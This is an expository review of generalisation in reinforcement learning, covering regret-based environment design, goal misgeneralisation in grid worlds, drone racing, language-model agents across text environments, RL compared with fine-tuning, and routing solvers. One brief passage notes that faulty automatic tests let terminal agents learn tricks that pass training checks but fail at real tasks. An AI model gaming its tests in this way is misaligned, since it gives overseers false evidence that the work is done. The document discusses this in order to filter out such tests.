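In the main theorem, the policy observes the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal in every level and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has regret of at most ε under every distribution, including the one at deployment. The policy in the example would not meet this bound, because an adversary could choose only distinguishing levels, where the policy's regret might be close to 1.

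The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds, but not in CoinRun. In one, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept going to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. Methods that favour levels with high estimated regret all succeeded when 1% of levels did, and some needed even fewer. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, training on random levels was enough when 1% of levels had the cheese off the dish.

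The third task, Keys and Chests, rewards the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Chests were plentiful in most training levels and scarce at test time, when agents tended to collect far more keys than they could use. One of the regret-based methods did worse here than training on random levels. It estimated the best achievable return in a level from the highest return the agent had achieved there. Agents rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated regret in the levels most like those at test time. When the researchers computed the best return exactly, the same method succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero proportion they tried, down to 1 level in 100,000.

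When the method started with no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only if it could create them by editing other levels. It also needs the reward to be correct in those levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get it wrong in such rare cases.

### Whether the agent was told which goal was meant

One objection is that the original CoinRun agent made no mistake, because both goals fitted its training equally well and nobody told it which one they meant. Koch and colleagues anticipate this and reply that the ambiguity makes the problem difficult, since realistic environments will also contain features that accompany the reward in training but not later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the designers did specify the goal correctly, because the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin. Shah and colleagues distinguish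 between incorrect feedback and correct feedback that is consistent with several goals.

The objection seems right about the agent that never saw a moved coin. No learning method could have identified the coin as the goal from those rewards alone, so the problem was the choice of levels. But the objection doesn't apply to the mice that kept going to the corner even though some of their training levels had the cheese elsewhere.

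Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each monster it meets, while shields earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. They trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and collecting shields made sense. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. It had received a point for apples and nothing for shields during training, but it had rarely needed to act on the difference. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did experience periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200 steps.

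## Drone racing on unseen tracks: varied and adaptive training

In drone racing, a small four-rotor drone has to fly through a series of gates in order, as fast as it can without crashing. Reinforcement learning has produced policies that beat human champions on a track the policies were trained on, but on a different track these policies often crash before finishing a lap. Human pilots can usually get round an unfamiliar track at the first attempt. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained a single policy to do the same and flew it on a real drone.

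### What a policy learns from one track

The policy receives the drone's orientation and velocities, its own previous action and the relative positions of the next two gates. It outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates. None of these inputs identifies the track, so in principle a policy trained on one track could fly another.

A policy can do well on a fixed track without learning to handle a new one. Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies that saw either one upcoming gate or two. On a fixed track, their laps took 8.20 and 8.14 seconds respectively. Seeing the second gate hardly mattered there because the one-gate policy could memorise what came after the next gate. When the researchers trained and tested with randomly displaced gates, the one-gate policy crashed in 23.0% of test runs and the two-gate policy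 in 2.5%.

Green and colleagues looked for this kind of memorising in policies trained on a single track. They added a gate to the path one policy already flew, so the drone did not need to change course. The drone cleared the extra gate, then lost control and crashed. Another policy, trained on a track whose first turn was to the right, also turned right on a new track that started with a left turn.

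### Four changes to training

The new policy trains with PPO on 96 simulated tracks at once, so every update draws on all of them. When the researchers instead trained on four tracks one after another, success on the earlier tracks fell to zero each time a new one began, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

A generator creates the tracks by scattering points in a box, fitting a smooth closed curve to them and placing gates at equal distances along the curve, facing along it. It rejects tracks whose gates are too close together or too near the edge of the box. The curve provides at least one smooth path through all the gates, which matters because gates placed independently at random can form a track that no drone could fly.

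Each track stays in use until the agent stops improving on it. To judge this, the algorithm takes the rewards from the last 600 training iterations on that track and computes their rank correlation with time, ρ, which is 1 if they rise steadily and 0 if they show no trend. It then replaces the track with probability

$$p_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{1 + 1000\,\rho^2}$$

This is 0.4% for a correlation of 0.5, 9% for 0.1 and 100% for 0. The rule doesn't distinguish a track the agent has mastered from one on which it always crashes, but further practice achieves little on either. Training replaced about 3,000 tracks, so the agent saw roughly 3,100, comparable to the thousands of levels agents needed in Procgen.

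The last change is an L2 penalty on the network's weights, which had also helped in CoinRun.

### Success on forty new tracks

The researchers tested each policy 25 times on each of 40 new tracks. Their main score is the average of 1 divided by the fastest lap time, with failures counted as 0, so a policy that completed every track in 5 seconds would score 0.2. They compared their policy with single-track policies and with an earlier method from the same laboratory. *Environment as Policy* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) introduced that method, in which a second agent moves the gates during training and gets the highest reward for tracks of medium difficulty.

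| Policy | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New policy, given gate positions | 69.8% | 0.165 |
| New policy, given camera images | 60.8% | 0.052 |
| Environment as Policy | 2.4% | 0.022 |
| Single-track policy | 0.0% | 0.0003 |

The camera version receives an 84-by-84-pixel image in which the next gate is brightest and later ones are dimmer. It still needs the drone's orientation and velocities as separate inputs. Its laps seem to take about 12 seconds, judging by its success rate divided by its score, compared with about 4 seconds for the version given gate positions.

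The same calculation for Environment as Policy gives laps of about one second. This is impossible, since the policy takes nearly five seconds on the shortest tracks, so the two figures must come from different runs or settings. The paper's headline claim that it generalises 7.4 times better is based on the scores, while the success rates differ by a factor of 29.

The test set also favours the new policy, because 31 of the 40 tracks come from the generator that supplied its training tracks and so involve no distribution shift for it. In its own tests, Environment as Policy had completed six unseen human-designed tracks every time, both in simulation and on a real drone. The unfamiliar generator probably contributed to its drop to 2.4%. Green and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how their policy performs with other families of tracks, moving gates or new obstacles.

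The ablations, which removed one part at a time, suggest that the generator matters most. Replacing it with uniformly random gate placement cut the score from 0.165 to 0.081. Adaptive switching raised the score by about 10% compared with never changing the tracks, while switching at random lowered it by 3%. The switching experiments left out the L2 penalty and reached a best score of about 0.11, so the penalty appears to account for much of the gap between that and 0.165. The penalty needs careful tuning, since the best coefficient was 10⁻⁵ and values of 10⁻⁴ or more harmed training.

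Adding memory lowered the score by 13%, although memory was essential in the guessing game. The drone already has data on its own motion and the next two gates, so it has little left to infer from earlier observations.

### Lap times in simulation and on hardware

The version given gate positions then flew four human-designed tracks on a real drone, with no training outside the simulator. It completed all its laps, six per track. These are the lap times in seconds:

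| Track | Single-track policy, simulated | New policy, simulated | New policy, real | Environment as Policy, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 8 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 3.27 | 4.75 |
| BigS | 4.10 | 4.51 | 4.63 | 7.51 |
| Kidney | 2.34 | 3.20 | 3.51 | 4.94 |
| SplitS | 4.70 | 5.14 | 5.28 | crashed |

Real laps took 6.6% longer than simulated ones on average. The gap is small, but the test left out much of the difficulty of real-world flight because an external motion-capture system measured the drone's position and a workstation ran the policy and sent commands to the drone. The camera version has results only from simulation.

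Generality slowed the new policy more than the paper suggests. The paper reports that it was 14.52% slower than the single-track policies, but this figure divides the difference by the new policy's own lap time. Relative to the single-track laps, its laps took 18% longer on average, from 9% on SplitS to 37% on Kidney. With further training on one track, the resulting policies matched or beat the single-track ones after about a quarter as many training iterations, although a policy tuned in this way is no longer zero-shot.

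The paper also reports that the new policy is 37.73% faster than Environment as Policy. However, the times it gives for the older method are identical to those Wang and colleagues published in 2024. In that earlier paper, single-track policies took 4.26, 9.25 and 4.26 seconds on the first three tracks, and the 2026 single-track policies are 40% to 56% faster. Something other than the method for generalising must have made the drones faster between the two papers, so better training tracks can't explain the whole improvement.

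### Making reality one more random draw

Many projects that move a policy from simulator to hardware use domain randomisation. The designer lists properties of the simulator that may be wrong, such as friction, mass, delays or lighting, and chooses a range for each. Each training episode uses new values ξ drawn from these ranges, and the policy is trained to maximise its average return, E[R(π, ξ)]. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) reasoned in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that with enough variation, the real world might look to the network like one more variant of the simulator.

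They tested this by training a network to locate objects on a table, a task that involves no reinforcement learning. The simulated images were crude, with random colours and patterns on every surface, random lighting and up to ten irrelevant objects. The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated ones. It had still overfitted the simulator, but its estimates were accurate enough to guide a robot's grasp.

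Drone researchers have randomised both appearance and physics during training. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) describes a camera-based neural network that guided a real drone after training only on unrealistic simulated images. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) randomises the drone's physical properties so that one network can race physically different drones.

The designer still has to know roughly what the real system is like. Tobin and colleagues placed their simulated camera by hand to match the real one, then moved it at random within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that engineers usually calibrate the simulator first so that the random variants cover the real system. Wider ranges are more likely to cover it but make the task harder to learn. If nobody thinks to vary a property, such as the coin's position in CoinRun,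 randomising the others may not help.

Random variation can also be an inefficient way to teach a hard skill. When Wang and colleagues moved the gates at random during training, the resulting policy completed two of their six test tracks and failed every time on the other four.

### Replaying levels that still surprise the agent

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) chooses training levels according to the errors in the agent's value estimates. These errors are small on easy levels, where the agent correctly predicts success, and on impossible levels, where it learns to predict failure. They are largest on levels that the agent can solve only some of the time, where practice should help most.

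The algorithm scores each level by the average size of these errors on the last visit and ranks the levels by score. In the Procgen experiments, it chose a level to replay with probability

$$P(l) = 0.9\,P_{\text{score}}(l) + 0.1\,P_{\text{stale}}(l)$$

The first term depends steeply on rank, making the top-ranked level 1,024 times as likely to be chosen as the second-ranked level. The second term favours levels the agent hasn't visited for a long time, because their scores are out of date. Using either term alone brought no benefit.

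This rival method gained 28% over plain PPO on new Procgen levels, and 76% when combined with automatic image augmentation. In a difficult grid maze, agents that replayed levels from a set of 6,000 did better on new levels than agents that drew uniformly from about four billion, although this comparison rests on three runs. One weakness is that the value function can memorise a level. Its errors on that level then shrink, and the algorithm moves on even if the policy has learned nothing general there.

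Green and colleagues use a similar idea with a different signal, the trend in rewards. They did not compare the two on drones.

### Building levels with high regret

Replay can only choose among levels that a generator happens to produce. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, train a network to build them. It looks for levels with high regret, which is again the best achievable return minus the agent's own. Suppose the network can build three levels:

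| Level | Agent's return | Best achievable return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle curve | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Hairpin bend | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Gate behind a solid wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random selection would spend a third of training on the walled-off gate. A network trained to minimise the agent's return would always choose that gate, and the agent would learn nothing. A network that maximises regret chooses the hairpin. Once practice raises the agent's return on the hairpin to 7.5, the regret there falls to 0.5, and the gentle curve becomes the better choice.

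The best achievable return is usually unknown, so the method, PAIRED (protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design), estimates it by training a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels. The level builder's reward is the antagonist's return minus the first agent's, so it gets no reward for a level that neither can solve. In the experiments, the builder placed the walls of small mazes. Agents trained with PAIRED later solved two difficult human-designed mazes in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained against a builder that minimised their return solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random layouts never solved either.

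The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If both agents fail on a solvable level, its measured regret is zero and the builder gets no reward for producing it. Dennis and colleagues prove that the first agent minimises its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the builder and antagonist jointly make the best response to the first agent. They acknowledge that training several agents together may never converge. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) is a later attempt to make the method more stable. Green and colleagues considered that finding the best possible lap for every drone track would take too much computation.

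### Caution as the price of variety

Minimising regret can favour a cautious policy. Suppose a return of 100 is possible on each of three tracks. A fast policy gets 100 on two of them but crashes on the third and gets 0, while a cautious one gets 60 on all three. The fast policy has the higher average, 67 against 60, but its largest regret is 100 and the cautious policy's is 40. Dennis and colleagues use a similar example to argue for minimax regret, because the cautious policy never fails, though someone who wanted to win races might prefer the fast policy.

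Song and colleagues found that, on a single track, training with randomly displaced gates slowed laps on the original layout by 2.2%, from 8.14 to 8.32 seconds. Adding a reward for flying near the centre of each gate cut the crash rate on displaced layouts from 2.5% to 0.6%, but slowed laps on the original layout further, to 8.48 seconds.

Policies trained on varied tracks do not always perform much worse than track-specific ones. *Strategizing at Speed* (2026) describes a policy trained on just four varied tracks to race against an opponent. In simulation on unseen tracks, it was only marginally worse than policies trained for those tracks, and it consistently beat a conventional planner that predicts the opponent's path.

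### Deleting old training data

More training data can also do harm, at least when some of it is out of date. *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with two parts. A policy receives the physical properties of the environment, such as gravity or pendulum length, and a separate network estimates those properties from the last few states and actions. The estimator trains in six rounds. After each round, the agent uses the improved estimator to collect more data, so the early data come from situations the agent will no longer meet.

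The researchers deleted a random fraction of the stored data after every round. If the fraction is 20%, only 41% of the first round's data remain by the fifth. They measured how far the agent fell short of one told the true properties, in the environment where the shortfall was worst. Averaged over six simulated tasks, the shortfall changed as follows:

| Estimator | All data kept | Some data deleted |
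|---|---|---|
| Small network | 82% | 53% |
| Large network | 57% | 62% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 50% | 43% |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 48% | 43% |

Deletion helped the small network and the two networks with memory, but not the large network. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of deletion, because the figures in the last column use the best of three deletion rates.

The researchers attribute the benefit to removing stale data while keeping some variety, but this doesn't fully explain the small network's improvement. In a further test on two of the tasks, the small network's shortfall was 67% with a random sample drawn equally from old and new data, compared with 94% with the deletion method that favours recent data.

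This is not evidence against training in more environments, since the agents had the same 300 training environments whether or not the researchers deleted data. The drone policy also avoids this problem because PPO learns only from recent flights. When its algorithm replaces a track, it changes where the next data will come from.

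## Language-model agents trained in a single environment

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions the model writes and returns the results as text. In a shopping task, the model might write a search query, receive a list of products and click on one. The state is the whole exchange so far, an action is one message from the model, and the reward often arrives only at the end. Unlike the drone and game-playing agents, a language model has learned from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so its new skills might carry over more easily to other environments.

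Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested this with two Qwen2.5 models, which have 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model in one of five text environments and tested it in all five:

- WebShop, an online shop where the agent has to find a product that fits a description.
- SearchQA, where it answers questions with the help of a search engine.
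- TextCraft, where it crafts items from the game Minecraft.
- ALFWorld, a simulated household with tasks such as heating or cleaning an object.
- BabyAI, a grid world described in words, which lists the available actions at every step.

The training method was GRPO, which does without a value function. The agent attempts each task several times, eight in this study, and GRPO compares the reward r of each attempt with the others:

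$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the other six fail with a reward of 0, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Skills learned on easy tasks carried over well to hard tasks in the same environment. The researchers classed tasks as easy or hard according to how often the untrained 7B model solved them. Training on easy shopping tasks alone raised the model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 after training on the hard tasks themselves. The benefit was smaller in the search environment, where training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1.

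Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. This order gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment, so the advantage isn't consistent.

### From one environment to another

These are the 7B model's scores in all five environments:

| Trained in | Shopping | Search | Crafting | Household | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No environment | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
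| Shopping | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| Search | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| Crafting | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| Household | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| Grid world | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training in the household environment added 65.4 points there but an average of only 3.1 points in the other four environments. Across all five, training added an average of 41 points in the environment the agent trained in and 3.4 points in the others. More than half of the total gain in unfamiliar environments came from the grid world, where training in any of the other four helped. Excluding the grid world, the average gain in unfamiliar environments was only 1.7 points.

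Xi and colleagues attribute the differences to the background knowledge a task requires and the form of its observations and actions. Training on search raised the shopping score by 18.5 points, and both tasks depend on writing good queries. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, while the search-trained model picked out the key details. Transfer to the household environment is harder because it returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, which gives the agent no hint about what would work.

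Grid-world training cut the 7B model's shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. The researchers think the agent came to depend on the list of available actions and could not choose valid ones without it. However, the same training raised the 3B model's shopping score from 15.3 to 28.4, which this explanation doesn't predict. The five environments also differ in several ways, so comparing them can't establish which difference matters most.

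Transfer was worse still in a similar experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated science laboratory. Training in one environment lowered the score in another in 16 of 18 comparisons. This may be partly because the starting models, unlike the Qwen models, had already received some training in several of the test environments, and further training elsewhere could undo its effects.

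Liu and colleagues found that training in Sokoban and the laboratory did the least damage. Both environments combined long descriptions with long sequences of actions, while realism seemed to matter little. Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, so the team tested the effect of longer descriptions directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that a wall is blue, to the observations in about half of the training episodes. This resembles the random variation used to train drones. Judging by the reported scores, the added text raised the combined score in unfamiliar environments by 6% to 33% in all six settings. But 14 of the 15 individual scores were still below those of the model before reinforcement learning, so the text mostly reduced the damage.

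### Training in several environments

An obvious remedy is to train in more than one environment. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then another, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The second round of training lowered the score in the first environment by only 2 points on average. For instance, an agent trained on shopping and then crafting scored 82.5 in crafting, and its shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. The largest loss was 9.3 points, in crafting after training on search. By contrast, the drone policies' success on earlier tracks fell to zero when training moved to a new one.

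Agents were more likely to lose performance in environments they had not trained in. An agent trained in crafting scored 38.3 in shopping, but a second round of training in the grid world reduced this to 23.0. An agent first trained in shopping kept almost all of its shopping score after the same second round. The order of training also affected performance. Training in the grid world and then in search gave a household score of 24.1, compared with 14.1 for the reverse order.

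The team also trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks mixed together. Final scores were similar, but the agents trained in sequence lost more of what they had learned on the household and search tasks. Mixed training gave good results in all five environments, but its effect on an unfamiliar one is unknown because none was left for testing.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

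These results may seem to contradict a well-known claim that reinforcement learning generalises while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorises. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers word by word. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. One task was to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 at test time, and the instructions stated the rule each time.

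Suppose the cards are 2, 3, 4 and a king. Under the training rule, the king counts as 10, so 10 × 3 − 4 − 2 = 24 is a solution. Under the test rule, it counts as 13, so the same formula gives 33 and the model needs a new solution, such as 13 + 3 + 4 × 2. In a second task, the model followed walking directions through a city. It used compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" at test time.

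| Task at test time | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The card scores are the percentage of games solved, and the navigation scores are the percentage of correct steps. Reinforcement learning clearly did better than SFT, but it gained only 3 to 3.5 points on the card games, about the same as the average gain in unfamiliar environments in the Qwen experiments.

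The two claims are compatible because they use different baselines. Chu and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with SFT, while Xi and colleagues compare it with the untrained model. Reinforcement learning can therefore do far less harm than SFT and still bring little benefit outside its training environment.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compare reinforcement learning with both SFT and the original model. They used each method to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same mathematics problems, then tested the models on mathematics and on five sets of general questions. On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, the original model scored 40.0, the SFT model 69.2 and the reinforcement-learning model 71.4. Their average scores on the general questions were 53.7, 40.8 and 55.6. On these questions, reinforcement learning beat SFT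 by about 15 points but improved on the original model by only about 2. On one set, CommonsenseQA, it beat SFT by 46 points but scored 1.5 below the original.

A smaller model with 4 billion parameters gained 10 points on the general questions. Most of the gain came from CommonsenseQA, where its original score of 20% was no better than guessing among five options.

### Why reinforcement learning does less damage

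To see what each method changed, Shi and colleagues trained a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the internal activity of several models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate set of weights for the original, SFT and reinforcement-learning models. A feature is shared if these weights are about equally large, and specific to one model if that model has nearly all the weight. SFT created many specific features, mostly early in training, while reinforcement learning created few and kept most of the original features.

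The proposed explanation for this is the kind of feedback each method gives. SFT trains the model to copy a teacher's whole line of reasoning, while reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so the model can reach it in its own way.

They then looked for features that might cause the transfer, using general questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. They found 50 such features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model. Switching these off made the reinforcement-learning models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, and amplifying them in the original models corrected 13% to 56%. This suggests that the original models already had much of the required knowledge. But because the original models started with every question wrong and the reinforcement-learning models with every question right, any disturbance could only raise the original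 models' scores and lower the others'. The effect would be more convincing if it were compared with the effect of changing the same number of random features.

Reinforcement learning also works only if the model already does something that earns reward. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, while one that started at 0.5% never did. When they gave partial credit for similar text, models could learn behaviour that was almost absent at the start. When only complete success is rewarded, developers often use SFT first to make success frequent enough. Chu and colleagues found that this was necessary in the card game, but that after too much SFT, reinforcement learning could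 not restore performance under the new rule.

Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT can be modest. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tested models on new combinations of familiar words and rules. On three versions of one benchmark, reinforcement learning raised a Llama model's average accuracy from 81.1% to 83.9%. Filtering SFT's training data for better examples may narrow the gap, as *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes.

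### Filtering environments for terminal agents

A terminal agent operates a computer by typing commands, for example to repair a program or process a file. Developers often use language models to generate its training environments, each with a task and an automatic test that determines the reward. A faulty test may accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one, and the agent can then learn tricks that work only in training.

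Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, address this with a recipe called RIVER. They started from the environments released with *Tmax* (2026) and checked each for eight kinds of fault, such as weak tests or instructions that didn't match the tests. More than 60% had at least one fault. They then had a stronger model attempt each remaining task twice, and discarded those it failed both times. This left about 3,500 environments, fewer than 30% of the original collection.

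They trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the filtered set. The improvement from reinforcement learning was on average 106% larger than with the full set on Terminal-Bench-Lite, and 30% larger on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. The results for the full set came from its creators' report, so small differences in set-up may have contributed to the gap. The filter also removed tasks that were too difficult, so better tests may not account for the whole gain. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) applies an even stricter filter for both quality and difficulty, keeping only 127 of 47,678 environments.

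In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues trained an 8B model on only two of eight kinds of task, debugging and system administration. Its success rate on new tasks of all eight kinds rose from 32.3% to 49.2%, compared with 53.9% after training on all eight. Its success rate on data-processing tasks, which were not included in the training, rose from 29.2% to 47.7%. Transfer was much better than between shopping and household tasks, probably because all eight kinds use the same terminal and form of action.

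The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning mainly teaches general habits, such as checking results or abandoning a failed approach, which the agent combines with skills it already has. An agent's habits predicted its success better than the particular skills it used. But rewarding agents for checking their work made them check more often without solving more tasks. Penalising repeated commands did improve scores, so at least one of the habits seems to contribute directly to success.

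### Evidence from larger models

Most of these models are small, with 3 to 11 billion parameters, and RIVER's largest has 27 billion. Evidence from much larger models is encouraging but less detailed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) trained a version of its model, which has more than 600 billion parameters, on tasks from 1,827 synthetic environments, such as planning a trip within a budget. This version improved on tool-use benchmarks whose environments it had not seen in training. Reinforcement learning on programming and search alone did not improve those scores, so a large model can also fail to transfer what it learns.

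The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes broader transfer, in which large-scale training on programming tasks also improved the model's results on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The two reports cover different models, training tasks and benchmarks, so they don't directly conflict. Both developers trained on thousands of varied tasks, so neither result shows whether a large model trained only on something as narrow as the grid world would avoid the 7B model's losses.

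## What a routing solver learns from evenly scattered points

A neural routing solver can train on tens of millions of instances, whereas a language-model agent may have only a few text environments. But the points in the solver's training instances are usually scattered evenly over a square, while real customers cluster in towns.

Much of the research on this problem uses two solvers that learn by reinforcement learning. *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) introduced the Attention Model. *POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020), short for policy optimisation with multiple optima, kept that model's basic network but changed the training method.

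### How the Attention Model builds a tour

The network has two parts. An encoder reads the whole map once, and a decoder then picks the points one at a time. For the travelling salesman problem, the procedure is as follows:

1. The encoder turns each point's two coordinates into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding.
2. Three attention layers update the embeddings. In each layer, every point takes in a weighted mix of information from all the points, so its embedding comes to describe its surroundings as well as its position.
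3. The decoder combines the average of all the embeddings with those of the last point visited and the first point, to which the tour has to return. It uses this combination to gather information from the unvisited points, and the result is a vector q that represents the current situation.
4. The decoder compares q with a vector k_j computed from the embedding of each point j, which gives the point a score u_j.
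5. It masks the points already visited by setting their scores to minus infinity, converts the scores into probabilities and chooses the next point.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the tour is complete. The formulas for the last two steps are

$$u_j = \begin{cases} 10\,\tanh\!\left(\dfrac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{128}}\right) & \text{if } j \text{ is unvisited} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_i e^{u_i}}$$

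If three points remain, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. A visited point has a probability of exactly zero, so the solver cannot produce an invalid tour.

Kool and colleagues trained the network with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, using the negative of the tour's length as the return. They compared each sampled tour with a baseline tour, which the best version of the network so far built on the same map by always choosing the most likely next point.

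On new uniform instances with 100 points, tours built this way were 4.53% longer than the optimum, compared with 24.73% for tours built by always going to the nearest unvisited point. When the network sampled 1,280 tours and kept the shortest, its gap to the optimum fell to 2.26%.

### A tour from every starting point

A closed tour has no natural beginning, so the same best tour can start at any of its points. The Attention Model nevertheless learns to prefer certain starting points, and its first choice strongly influences the rest of the tour. POMO removes that choice. On a map of N points, it builds N tours, one from each point, and uses their average return as the baseline:

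$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(R(\tau^i) - b(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau^i \mid s), \qquad b(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(\tau^j)$$

Here s is the instance, τⁱ is the tour that starts at point i, and R(τⁱ) is the negative of its length. p_θ(τⁱ|s) is the product of the probabilities of every choice after the starting point.

Suppose three starting points lead to tours of length 7.9, 8.1 and 8.3. The average return is −8.1, so the advantages are +0.2, 0 and −0.2. The update makes the choices in the first tour more likely and those in the third less likely, while the second tour has no effect. GRPO makes a similar comparison for language models.

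The comparison is fair because the best tour has the same length from every start. POMO's advantages also average zero on each map. With the Attention Model's baseline, the advantages are mostly negative because a sampled tour rarely beats one built from the most likely choices.

Kwon and colleagues compared the two training methods on the same network, building a single tour for each 100-point map. The gap was 1.07% with POMO and 3.51% with the original method. Taking the best of POMO's 100 starts reduced its gap to 0.46%, and running POMO on eight flipped and rotated copies of each map as well reduced it to 0.14%.

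The symmetry is weaker in the capacitated vehicle routing problem, because only some customers can come first in an optimal solution. Kwon and colleagues had POMO start a solution from every customer anyway. With 100 customers, its solutions were 0.32% longer than those of LKH3, a strong conventional solver.

### Sixty-five million maps of one kind

Kool and colleagues generated 128 million fresh instances for most of their networks, and Kwon and colleagues generated up to 200 million. *MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent set-up with 6,500 epochs of 10,000 instances, or 65 million in total.

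With 100 points each, those maps contain 13 billion coordinates, far too many for a standard POMO network of about 1.2 million weights to memorise. It can fit the distribution instead, which is narrower than one might expect from so many maps. The chance that a particular quarter of the square contains none of 100 random points is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. The chance that any of the 65 million maps has an empty quarter is below 1 in 10,000. A solver trained this way has almost certainly never had to cross the kind of large empty area that is common in maps with a few tight clusters.

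Yi and colleagues conclude that solvers mostly learn statistical patterns in their training distribution rather than the structure of routing. In their tests with 100 points, POMO had a gap of 0.88% on uniform instances and 3.89% on clustered ones.

### Sweeping round the map

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, September 2026) examines the order in which solvers visit points to see what these regularities look like in practice. It uses the released versions of the Attention Model and POMO, both trained on uniform maps of 100 points. Each solver built one tour per map by taking its most likely choice at each step. The researchers left out POMO's extra starts and flipped copies because these could hide the underlying policy.

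They first measured direction by drawing a line from the starting point to the second point of the tour and recording the angle between this line and the line from the starting point to each later point. Averaged over many maps, the angle moved steadily clockwise for POMO and anticlockwise for the Attention Model. Other solvers had no consistent direction.

The direction itself is probably an accident of training. A tour and its reverse have the same length, so they earn the same reward. Similarly, CoinRun's training rewards did not distinguish between going for the coin and going to the end of the level. The Attention Model also tends to go clockwise, not anticlockwise, when it solves vehicle routing problems.

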